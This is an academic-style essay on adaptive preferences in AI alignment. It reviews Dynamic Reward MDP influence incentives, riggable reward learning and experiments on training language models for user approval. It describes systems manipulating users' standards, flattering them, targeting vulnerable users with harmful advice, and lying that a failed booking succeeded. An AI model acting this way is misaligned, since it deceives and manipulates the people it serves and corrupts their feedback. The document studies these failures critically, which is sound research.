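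In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain why informed preferences are not enough. When somebody's preference changes because they have learned something, a system has a reason to favour the later preference. When it changes because they have adapted to an oppressive or addictive environment, the new preference is no better informed than the old one, so the system has no such reason. It could combine what the person wanted at different times, but somebody would have to decide how much weight to give each time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that choosing between a person's preferences requires some standard beyond the preferences themselves.

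Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, which society would have to agree on. Such an assistant would admit that it is unsure what a person values, help them make an informed choice, and leave room for their values to develop without manipulating them. This would prevent some of the errors above, because an assistant that is unsure what the woman's calm means would not immediately conclude that she has lost nothing. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that the assistant would still have to learn what each user prefers, and that it is not obvious which changes in a person's values are legitimate. The problem of adapted preferences would therefore recur whenever the assistant tried to work out what a particular person wants.

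Direct replies to the argument from adaptation are hard to find, and several papers from 2026 develop the wider criticism of preferences instead. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' argument and objects that current methods of training language models on human preferences treat those preferences as uniform and unchanging. *Position* (2026), a workshop paper subtitled *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argues that AI should not follow aggregated preferences. It recommends that systems aim at competence within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and the law, and adapt to people's differing values only within those limits. This approach might stop a system from acting on a destructive preference, but it gives less guidance about someone who wants too little, since a system could be honest, accurate and lawful while helping her get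 only the little she asks for.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) comes closer to the problem of adaptation. It argues that people have preferences at several levels and over different lengths of time, and that a system matched to a single snapshot of them may misrepresent people's longer-term commitments. It also argues that people form their preferences partly by interacting with the system. If so, satisfying those preferences cannot show whether the system respected what people wanted or shaped it.

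## Why a learner may change feelings instead of outcomes

So far the learner has only observed people and could misread how they had adapted. Once it can act, it can also cause them to adapt, and it may have good reason to if it counts their approval as success.

### Rewarding machines for human happiness

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, proposed giving machines emotions instead of laws, because laws are ambiguous and a very intelligent machine might look for loopholes. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness from people's faces, voices and body language, then build this ability permanently into more intelligent machines as their source of reward. People's happiness would then reinforce whatever the machine had been doing. Hibbard recognised that a machine maximising average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy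 people to raise the average, so he wanted machines to value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard replied in *Re* (2006), an email to several mailing lists, that by the time anyone could build such a machine, it would recognise human expressions better than people do. He argued that since no person would mistake a molecular picture for a happy human, the machine wouldn't either. He added that he had already moved on to a design in which the machine keeps learning what happiness looks like.

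Better recognition may stop a machine from mistaking pictures for happy people, but it doesn't help if the machine alters people to make them happy, because it then recognises their happiness correctly. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that his original proposal might lead machines to alter people so that they express more happiness. He gives the example of a machine that first earns rewards by helping someone, then operates on their brain so that the rewards continue whether it helps or not. In his later design, the machine judges future outcomes by people's current values, partly so that it gains nothing by making people "easier to please".

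A system that recommends videos or gives advice can affect how satisfied people feel without operating on their brains, because it can influence what they believe, expect and compare themselves with.

### Dynamic Reward MDPs

Reinforcement learning usually represents a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). This specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available, how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and a single reward function that scores each step. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend this to a Dynamic Reward MDP, in which the person's reward function can change too. It has five parts:

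- S is the set of states that the outside world can be in.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states that the person can be in. Each cognitive state, θ, includes anything about the person that affects their evaluations, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions that the system can take.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′ when the system takes action a.
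- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that the person gives to that step when they are in cognitive state θ.

The same action can therefore change both the world and the person who evaluates it. Because a person may score the same step differently in different cognitive states, the designers have to decide whose scores count. The real-time objective adds up the scores that the person gives as each step happens:

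R_θ₀(step 0) + R_θ₁(step 1) + R_θ₂(step 2) + …

The final-reward objective instead takes the person as they are at the end, in cognitive state θ_H, and uses their scores for every step:

R_θ_H(step 0) + R_θ_H(step 1) + R_θ_H(step 2) + …

Carroll and colleagues compare the real-time objective to the way some recommender systems learn from clicks, which users make in whatever cognitive state they are in. A learner that adds up felt approval as it occurs would also use this objective, while one that waits until the end and asks people how satisfied they are with everything that happened would use the final-reward objective.

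### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. He scores the system's actions as follows:

| Bob's state | Score for doing nothing | Score for showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
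| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

The first exposure scores −100 because Bob is still in his original state when he judges it. Each later exposure scores 100. Over a horizon of H steps, always doing nothing earns 10H on the real-time objective, while exposing him at every step earns

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200.

On the final-reward objective, the converted Bob judges even the first exposure, so exposing him at every step earns 100H.

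| Steps | Always doing nothing, on either objective | Always exposing him, real-time | Always exposing him, final-reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | 1,000 |

Under the real-time objective, the best policy for horizons longer than two steps is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him that way, although he initially hates the idea. The final-reward objective is worse because his initial objection doesn't count, and influencing him is optimal even over a single step. The usual reason for judging things in hindsight is that people learn and their judgement improves, but here the system has chosen how Bob's judgement will change.

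Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an influence incentive when every optimal policy for it changes how the person's evaluations develop, compared with what would have happened had the system done nothing. These changes can be side effects, so the system need not intend to change anyone. The definition requires specifying what "doing nothing" means, which is awkward for a recommender that always has to show something.

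Under the real-time objective, Bob scores 800 points over ten steps if he becomes a conspiracy theorist and 100 if he doesn't. Carroll and colleagues argue that even if each score is right, the higher total shows he is better off only if scores can be added up over time and a point means the same to both versions of Bob. Bob couldn't protect himself by exaggerating, because the converted Bob could exaggerate too. Scoring the first exposure at −1,000 would stop influence from producing the higher total over ten steps only if the converted Bob's scores stayed the same.

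They also describe a case in which both versions of a person would prefer the system to do nothing. The original version scores doing nothing at 5 and influence at 0, while the influenced version scores them at 25 and 20. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The real-time objective therefore favours influence that the person never wants, only because the influenced version gives both options higher scores.

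But influence is not always bad. Carroll and colleagues give another example with exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates being nudged while she is tired, but is glad of it once she has more energy. Many people would accept nudging Diana but not converting Bob. A rule based only on the scores and how they change could not treat the two cases differently, so designers need some other reason for accepting one influence and rejecting the other.

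### Longer and shorter horizons

Carroll and colleagues' Theorem 1 shows that the problem with the real-time objective goes beyond examples like Bob's. It covers cases with finitely many states and actions, in which each action has a predictable result. The person starts with evaluations θ₀, and a particular action can change these permanently to θ₁. Let r̄ be the average score per step in the long run. An influence incentive exists for a sufficiently long horizon if some policy π satisfies

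r̄(π, s′, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε,

where ε is a positive number, s₀ is the starting state, s′ is the state just after the influence, and the maximum is over every policy π₀ that never changes the person's evaluations. In words, influence eventually pays if the system can get a higher average score from the changed person than it could ever get from the original one.

The proof works because the system loses points for influencing someone only once, while the benefit keeps accumulating. If changing someone loses 1,000 points but then gains one extra point per step, the total gain exceeds the loss after about 1,000 steps. Bob doesn't quite meet the theorem's conditions, since he returns to his original state whenever the system does nothing. But the reasoning is similar, because the converted Bob provides 90 more points per step.

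Shortening a system's horizon can prevent some kinds of influence but encourage others. A system that looked only two steps ahead would leave Bob alone, and one with a short horizon might not have time for more elaborate influence. But in another example, a misleading headline earns a higher score at first and then leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations. A system that looks one step ahead chooses the headline, while one that looks further ahead avoids it because losing the user's trust would lower its score by more than the headline raises it. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid such clickbait. However, a system with a longer horizon might learn to get users addicted. Carroll and colleagues also construct an artificial case in which influence is best for every odd horizon and for no even one.

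It can also be hard to tell how long a system's horizon is. Suppose a recommender chooses one video at a time, picking the one it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, and engineers repeatedly retrain it on the results. Carroll and colleagues argue that if its predictions became accurate enough, it would end up with the same policy as a system that planned the whole session.

### Illustration 1: raising the outcome or lowering the standard

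Carroll and colleagues leave open which changes should count as changes in a person's reward function. Someone who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want another, but it would be strange to say that their values have changed. They argue that in practice the answer depends on what the learning method can separate from preferences. A learner that relies on felt approval doesn't separate adaptation from preferences, because it observes only the gap between the outcome, x, and the adaptation level, a. The adaptation level therefore serves as θ, and the system can increase approval by raising x or by lowering a.

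Suppose the quality of a woman's life has been 8 for long enough that she is used to it, and λ is 0.5. The system can either raise that quality by 6 or leave it unchanged and lower her adaptation level by 6.

| Period | If her life improves: x and a | If her standard falls: x and a | Her feeling in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 and 8 | 8 and 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 14 and 11 | 8 and 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 14 and 12.5 | 8 and 6.5 | 1.5 |
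| 4 | 14 and 13.25 | 8 and 7.25 | 0.75 |

Her feelings are identical and add up to +12 either way, so the system gains nothing extra by improving her life. It will choose whichever is easier, which might be lowering her standard by showing her people whose lives are worse or hiding those whose lives are better. Once her standard has risen back to 8, the system can lower it again and gain another 12. Getting another 12 by improving her life would require raising it from 14 to 20.

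A system that maximised approval would also keep the girl in the earlier example home from school, because school raised her standard by more than it improved her life.

The two policies tie only if adaptation is complete. If a fixed ideal of 8 gets one-quarter of the weight in setting the woman's level, then after her life improves to 14 her level settles at 12.5, and she feels 1.5 in every period after that. Lowering her standard once has no lasting benefit, so a system with a long enough horizon would prefer to improve her life, unless it could easily keep lowering her standard or change her ideal as well. The lasting satisfaction of the Swedish lottery winners suggests that some improvements do have lasting effects.

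The definition of an influence incentive is broad. Improving the woman's life also eventually raises her adaptation level, a, from 8 to 14, so even ordinary help counts as influence if a is part of her cognitive state. A system can therefore have an influence incentive without doing anything wrong.

A system that minimises regret would face a similar choice with the fox. It could bring him the grapes, or convince him that he will never reach them and wait for him to decide that they are sour. Either would reduce his regret from 5 to 0.

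### Illustration 2: taking something away and giving it back

Now suppose, again with made-up numbers, that people close 0.8 of the gap in each period after a loss but only 0.2 after a gain. The system takes 6 away from the woman, waits until she is used to living at 2, and then gives it back. Her feelings during the loss add up to

−6 − 1.2 − 0.24 − … = −6 / 0.8 = −7.5,

and her feelings after the return add up to

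6 + 4.8 + 3.84 + … = 6 / 0.2 = 30.

The total is −7.5 + 30 = +22.5, although her life ends up where it started. If the system had left her alone, she would have felt 0 throughout. A system that maximises the total would therefore take things away and return them repeatedly. If it returned what it took after a single period, her feelings would be −6, 4.8 and 3.84, so the total would already be positive by the third period.

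This only works if people get over losses faster than they get used to gains. If they adapt to both at the same rate, the total is zero, and if they adapt more slowly to losses, it is negative. Much of the evidence on unemployment, disability and marriage points towards slower adaptation to losses. But the rate differs between losses, and the system could look for ones that people get over quickly. If people get over a loss faster when they believe it is permanent, as the colostomy patients seemed to, the system would do best to convince the woman that her loss is permanent and then surprise her by reversing it.

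### Rigging what the learner learns

A system may also be able to steer what it learns about people without changing them. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn a reward function while pursuing it. Its main example is a child who can't decide between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Success is easier for a banker, so the child will earn a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor".

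A learning process is riggable if the learner can change, by how it acts, the reward function that it will learn on average. More precisely, let h be everything that happens, and let e(h) be the average of the reward functions that the learner considers possible after h, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if, from any point in the learner's history, the sum over all h of

P(h | π) × e(h)

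is the same for every policy π. A stronger property is being uninfluenceable, which means that the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the learner can discover but not change. Whether the child's process has these properties depends on what the child believes about the parents:

| What the child believes | Does the choice of parent affect the average answer? | Can it affect the answer in a particular case? | Type of process |
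|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but on an unknown career | No | No | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to name either career, whatever the other says | No | Yes, if they disagree | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Yes | Yes | Riggable |

In the riggable case, the child asks the mother, and would do so even with a one-point penalty, because the reward would be 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 for asking the father. But the penalty is bad for both a future banker and a future doctor, so the child would be choosing the worse action by both reward functions.

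An agent can still manipulate its rewards when the learning process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent that will play chess as white or black, depending on a coin toss, and will be rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can switch the rewards so that it is rewarded for losing instead. Either way, it has an even chance of wanting white or black to win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the switch.

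A learner may also avoid information that would lower its score. Armstrong and colleagues simulated the child's choice on a small grid, where each move reduced the reward by 0.1. In one version, both parents would say "doctor" if asked. Until the agent asked, it treated the two careers as equally likely and counted half of the banker's reward of 10. Its best policy was therefore to go straight for the money without asking, which scored 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 by its own objective. Under the doctor's reward function, which asking would have revealed, the same policy earned −0.1. A system that learns from approval might similarly avoid asking people how they feel if it expects them to be unhappy.

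Armstrong and colleagues also compare two instructions about an envelope. If a machine must maximise the reward that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it can only find out what that reward is. If it must maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the reward itself. A learner that defines what people value by their reactions to its own actions is closer to the second case. A learner that relied only on reactions from before it acted would be safer in this respect, but people could not correct it afterwards. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable.

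### What the argument requires

For any of this to happen, the system must be able to change either people's evaluations or what it learns about them. The learner that only observed people could do neither. The system's objective must also reward it for the result, as the real-time and final-reward objectives do, and the gain must outweigh the losses within its horizon.

Even then, the argument is about the policy that scores best on a given objective, and a real system may never find that policy. For example, a system can't practise a kind of influence during training if that influence takes more steps than its training horizon. Carroll and colleagues use deliberately simple examples to show that such failures are possible, not how common they are. Researchers have begun to test the question on language models.

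Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows exactly how people would evaluate each outcome and how those evaluations would change, so their argument doesn't require it to misread anyone. More accurate recognition of happiness, which Hibbard offered in reply to Yudkowsky, would therefore not solve the problem. It might make the problem worse, since a system that understood people's feelings better would also better predict how to change them.

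## What systems trained on user approval have done

In theory, a system that counts approval as success may do better by changing people than by helping them. Researchers who look for this in practice could find any of the following:

- Winning approval without serving the user. A system tells someone that it has booked their flight when it hasn't. Their standards are the same as before, and they would be angry if they knew.
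- Changing the user's feelings or standards. After weeks with a flattering assistant, someone finds their friends less understanding than they used to.
- Producing lasting adaptation to something worse. Someone gets less than before, comes to expect less, and stays content with it.

Most of the evidence so far is about systems that get users' approval without benefiting them. Lasting adaptation is much harder to demonstrate because researchers have to follow real people for a long time.

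### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to please simulated users. They mostly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that behaved safely in nearly all of their tests before this training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, much as real users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Williams and colleagues trained the model to produce more of what earned good ratings, collected new conversations, and repeated the process.

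The researchers chose settings where they expected training on user approval to cause problems. Some users wanted support for a harmful habit and rated the model well when they got it. Others asked about politics or whether to try something risky. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage harmful habits, leave out risks and agree with extreme opinions.

Another group of simulated users wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed, which they couldn't see. They gave poor ratings when the model reported the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it suggested that the trip might not be a good idea. This resembles the crow who talks the fox out of wanting grapes, since the user can't have the ticket and the model makes it seem less desirable. But these conversations lasted only two turns, and simulated users have no lasting tastes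 to change.

Williams and colleagues then made only a few of the users vulnerable. In the therapy-style conversations, most users now rewarded sound advice, while a minority still rewarded encouragement of harmful habits. Even when that minority was 2 per cent of users, the model learned to recognise them from background details and to give harmful replies almost only to them. This behaviour gets more approval than treating everyone alike. If 98 users in 100 reward sound advice and two reward flattery, a model that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 good ratings, but one that gives each group what it rewards gets 100.

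Standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely detected the change, because the model behaved well with most people. Mixing in ordinary safety training data helped little, even when it made up three-quarters of the total. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the model from lying about the ticket, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead.

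The experiments show that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but they do not measure how often real products manipulate people. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their set-up were unrealistic. Training over as many as ten steps was unstable, so they could not properly test whether longer horizons strengthen the incentive to influence users, as they can in a Dynamic Reward MDP. They got similar results with larger models, of up to 27 billion parameters. They also cite a study by Wen and others from the same year, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions.

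### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, then began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the rollout. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree with users. The model had also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

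OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings alone.

Before the launch, OpenAI let a small number of users try the new version and compared their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' positive reactions. It later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

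This is the clearest case of a widely used product winning users' approval while its developer judged that it was serving them badly. Approval data also played some part in the correction, since OpenAI was monitoring user feedback when it recognised the problem that weekend. OpenAI's account doesn't include measurements of how users' standards or feelings changed.

### Flattery, judgement and ratings

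Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. In the test cases taken from an online forum where readers had agreed that the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time.

Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some got a chatbot that took their side, and others got one that didn't. Those with the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again. The preprint of this work, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and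 colleagues, 2025), reports that participants rated the flattering replies about 9 per cent higher in quality. A learner that relied on these ratings would learn to flatter people.

The experiment can't show whether flattering advice is worse than no advice, because everyone in it used a chatbot. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a group without one. Its 1,500 participants said which way they were leaning, then made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to someone else. The chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together when they used the chatbot than when they decided alone. The chatbot also made people slightly more accurate on questions that had a right answer. It seems to have provided enough useful information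 to outweigh the flattery.

Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a chatbot instructed to flatter people even more. Participants found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version. This doesn't necessarily contradict Cheng and colleagues' ratings, because their participants used either a flattering chatbot or one that didn't take their side, whereas both versions in Conlon and Schwardmann's study flattered people. Approval may rise with flattery up to a point and then fall. If so, training on approval would produce moderate flattery, which may be harder to notice than extreme flattery.

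Many users notice when an assistant flatters them. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Some users had tested the assistant by proposing deliberately bad ideas, and others told it to be more critical. Noshin and colleagues found the posts by searching for words connected with flattery, so their sample can't be used to estimate how common this vigilance is. They also found that people dealing with trauma or isolation often wanted affirming replies. A lonely person may approve of a comforting answer because they need comfort, so a learner would sometimes be right to trust their approval.

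### Ratings and regret in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated classifier to look for harm in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. About 1 in 1,300 conversations had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. About 1 in 2,100 contained signs that the user had actually come to believe something false. In about 1 in 5,600, the user seemed to have acted against their own values, typically by sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had written.

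To compare such conversations with users' ratings, Sharma and colleagues analysed over 500,000 others in which the user had clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

| What the conversation contained | Share of thumbs-up ratings, compared with the average |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions | Higher |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
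| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Much lower |

Users who had sent messages they hadn't written often regretted it, some immediately. Most of those who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret, because they still held the beliefs. So a learner that relied on regret to find its mistakes would detect that it had given someone the wrong words for a break-up, but not that it had convinced someone their family was spying on them. The second person is much like the fox, who can't regret missing grapes he believes are sour.

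The finding that regretted actions received low ratings is partly true by definition, because the classifier counted expressions of regret as a sign that someone had acted against their values. The classifier also examined each conversation separately, so if someone gave a thumbs-up on Monday and regretted the advice on Friday, the study would record only their approval. The study therefore doesn't establish how well ratings predict later regret.

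It also does not show that training on ratings caused the harmful replies. Sharma and colleagues tested this possibility indirectly, using a preference model, which predicts which replies people would favour so that developers can use its scores as a reward in training. Even a preference model designed to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes scored the disempowering ones higher. The test used 360 artificial conversations selected because they were likely to draw out such replies, so it gives little indication of how often this happens in ordinary training.

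### Wanting more and liking less

None of these studies followed people long enough to see their feelings adapt, but Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed people for four weeks in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal activity of a language model to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and acted as though they were getting to know the user. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions and asked them to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday.

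After each conversation, participants rated how engaging the model was, from 0 to 100. In the first session, the warm versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones. Ratings of the warm versions then fell by about 0.17 points per session, while those of the cold versions rose by about 0.19. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to about 4 points. A learner that relied on first-session ratings would have overestimated the later appeal of warmth by a factor of nearly three.

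This looks like hedonic adaptation, since people got used to both warmth and its absence. Participants rated the warm and cold versions as equally helpful throughout, so the initial difference had little to do with how useful the model was.

People came to like the warm versions less over time but stayed attached to them. Each week, participants reported how sad they felt when the conversations ended. They felt sadder with the warm versions, and this sadness grew faster. Most of the increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose access. People who had used a warm version also scored about 6 points higher on a 100-point scale of how inclined they were to seek AI companionship in future.

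Psychologists distinguish liking something, the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, the motivation to get more of it. Kirk and colleagues estimate that 23 per cent of participants came to want the model more while liking it less. They would expect one extra person to follow this pattern for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one. Over the month, the warm versions made no detectable difference to people's emotional health or loneliness.

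A system that learned from return visits would therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion about many of these people. One that tracked felt approval over the whole month would have done better, because that approval faded when the benefits failed to appear. However, products may increasingly offer the kind of warmth that is most appealing at first. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found a steady increase in their tendency to build relationships with users. Conlon and Schwardmann compared 54 models and found no clear increase in flattery over time.

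### Raising the standard for other people

Using an assistant can also change how people feel about other people. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies, the longest of which followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Most of them discussed their personal lives every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot. By the end, those who used the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent just as much time with other people.

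Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the flattering chatbot led participants to expect more of other people. People with the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the chatbot. With the flattering chatbot, this difference was only 0.13 points, and the narrower gap statistically explained about two-fifths of the drop in satisfaction. In the adaptation-level model, participants would be judging friends who were as good as before (the same x) by a higher standard (a higher a). The same thing happened to the girl whose schooling showed her how other children lived, except that she was better off for going to school.

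The effect was small. Ibrahim and colleagues also relied on surveys, so they can't rule out that people's conversations with friends actually got worse. If flattery makes people less willing to apologise, their friends may have become harder to talk to.

If a system is scored only on approval of its own replies, its score doesn't fall when its users become less happy with their friends. It may even benefit, because they may come back to it more often. In another of the studies, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without knowing which was which, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one. They mostly chose it because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them.

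### Has any system lowered people's expectations?

Ibrahim and colleagues found that people came to expect more and felt less satisfied, which is the opposite of the adaptation that worried Sen. There seems to be no published evidence that a deployed system has raised approval by getting people to expect less.

*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) used diaries and interviews to study 16 young adults who had romantic relationships with AI systems. Participants said that these relationships improved their well-being, but also that they had become less interested in romance with people. They might have grown content with a substitute for what they once wanted. But they also expected more of future partners and felt confident enough to wait for someone who would treat them well, so they may have become choosier instead of giving up. Elster's test would be whether their interest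 returned when they met someone suitable, which the study could not show.

There is also no good evidence that people stay content with a companion that takes the place of friends. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports a survey of 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to artificial characters, 439 of whom answered again about a year later. Those who kept using it for companionship tended to have lower well-being, apparently because they spent less time with other people. We wouldn't expect this if they had adapted fully, and the same was true of the Germans who fell into poverty. But participants chose for themselves whether to use the service, and nearly two-thirds did not answer the second survey, so the link may have other causes.

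To show that a system had lowered expectations, researchers would need to measure people's standards before and after they used it. They would have to find that approval rose because those standards fell, without any improvement in what people received. They would also need to check that the change lasted and that people had not merely started to use the rating scale differently. To attribute the change to training on approval, they would need to compare the system with a similar one trained for a different objective.

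No experiment described here does all of this. Williams et al. trained models on approval, but their simulated users had no standards that could decline over months. Kirk et al. and Ibrahim et al. studied real people, but they set the chatbots' behaviour themselves, so their results can't show what a system would learn to do to its users.

The cold versions in Kirk and colleagues' trial suggest how falling expectations could go unnoticed. Suppose a company replaces a good assistant with a cheaper one that is less pleasant and less helpful. Users complain at first, but their ratings recover over the next few weeks as they forget what the old assistant was like. If the company trains its next model on the later ratings, it will count the cheaper assistant's replies as successes.

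## When adapted contentment should be trusted

A learner could avoid mistakes like this by ignoring any contentment that followed a loss or a lack of options, but it would then ignore a great deal of ordinary contentment. People get over former lovers, retire from sports they were good at, and come to like towns they never meant to live in. *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* (Terlazzo, 2014) repeats Nussbaum's example of a child who gives up wanting to fly like a bird and so avoids a lifetime of frustration. Nobody thinks this child needs help. A learner that distrusted every adapted feeling would also overrule people who have made good lives for themselves after an injury or in a poor village. Philosophers have proposed several tests for deciding whose contentment to trust.

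### How the preference arose

In a process test, whether to trust a preference depends on how it formed. Elster distrusts a preference if an unconscious drive produced it, and Colburn distrusts a preference if it depends on an influence that stays hidden from the person. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn's argument does not show that anything is wrong with preferences formed this way.

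A preference formed under bad conditions isn't always worthless. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010), imagines Amy, a woman whose parents forced her to practise tennis relentlessly as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her talent. She is now free of them and still loves the game. Being banned from playing would be a real loss to her, no matter how she came to enjoy it.

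Breakey thinks critics of adaptive preferences have confused several changes that affect people very differently. Suppose a woman wants a paid job, but no employer in her town will hire women. Any of these could happen to her:

- **Moral condemnation.** She still wants a job but comes to believe that it is wrong for her to want one.
- **Resignation.** She still wants a job, but has learned that nothing she does will help, or that her wishes don't count.
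- **Hellenistic adaptation.** She stops wanting a job because wanting one was making her unhappy.
- **Sour grapes.** She concludes that paid work is bad for women, because she can't have it.
- **Negative habituation.** She dwells on the drawbacks of jobs until the thought of one disgusts her, although she would take one if it were offered.

Breakey defends only Hellenistic adaptation, which he names after the ancient Stoics and Epicureans, who thought it unwise to keep desires that one is unlikely to satisfy. He accepts that the woman's desires can change largely unconsciously, but she must still see jobs as they are. If she goes on to decide that her daughters shouldn't work either, even if employers change their minds, she has misjudged jobs as the fox misjudged the grapes.

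Breakey argues that many of Sen's and Nussbaum's examples involve resignation or moral condemnation, not a change in what people want. Nussbaum describes Vasanti, a woman in an abusive marriage who thought abuse was painful and bad, but part of a woman's lot. Vasanti never came to like the abuse, so a learner that could read her feelings would still detect her suffering.

### What the person is content with

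Process tests judge a preference by how it formed, so they don't measure whether someone has enough to eat. Nussbaum spoke to women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh who had no electricity, teachers or buses and didn't see this as bad, since they had never known anything else. They had adapted to what was available, like the child who stops wanting to fly, but people can reasonably expect to have teachers. Nussbaum thinks we can't distinguish the two cases without some account of which goods are central to a human life.

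Khader turns this idea into a definition with three parts. A preference is adaptive, in her sense, if

1. it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing,
2. the person formed it in conditions that do not support basic flourishing, and
3. we would expect the person to change it in conditions that do.

All three conditions must hold. A labourer who accepts too little food because he has always been poor probably meets them all. A monk who fasts after a comfortable upbringing fails the second, since his circumstances allowed him to eat well. Someone who grew up hungry and would keep fasting for religious reasons even if they became rich fails the third.

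The third condition resembles Elster's test of making an option available again, but it relies on a prediction, so nobody has to wait for the person's life to improve. If deprivation has shaped someone so thoroughly that better conditions wouldn't change their mind, their preference doesn't count as adaptive, so Khader's definition could miss some of the people whom deprivation has affected most.

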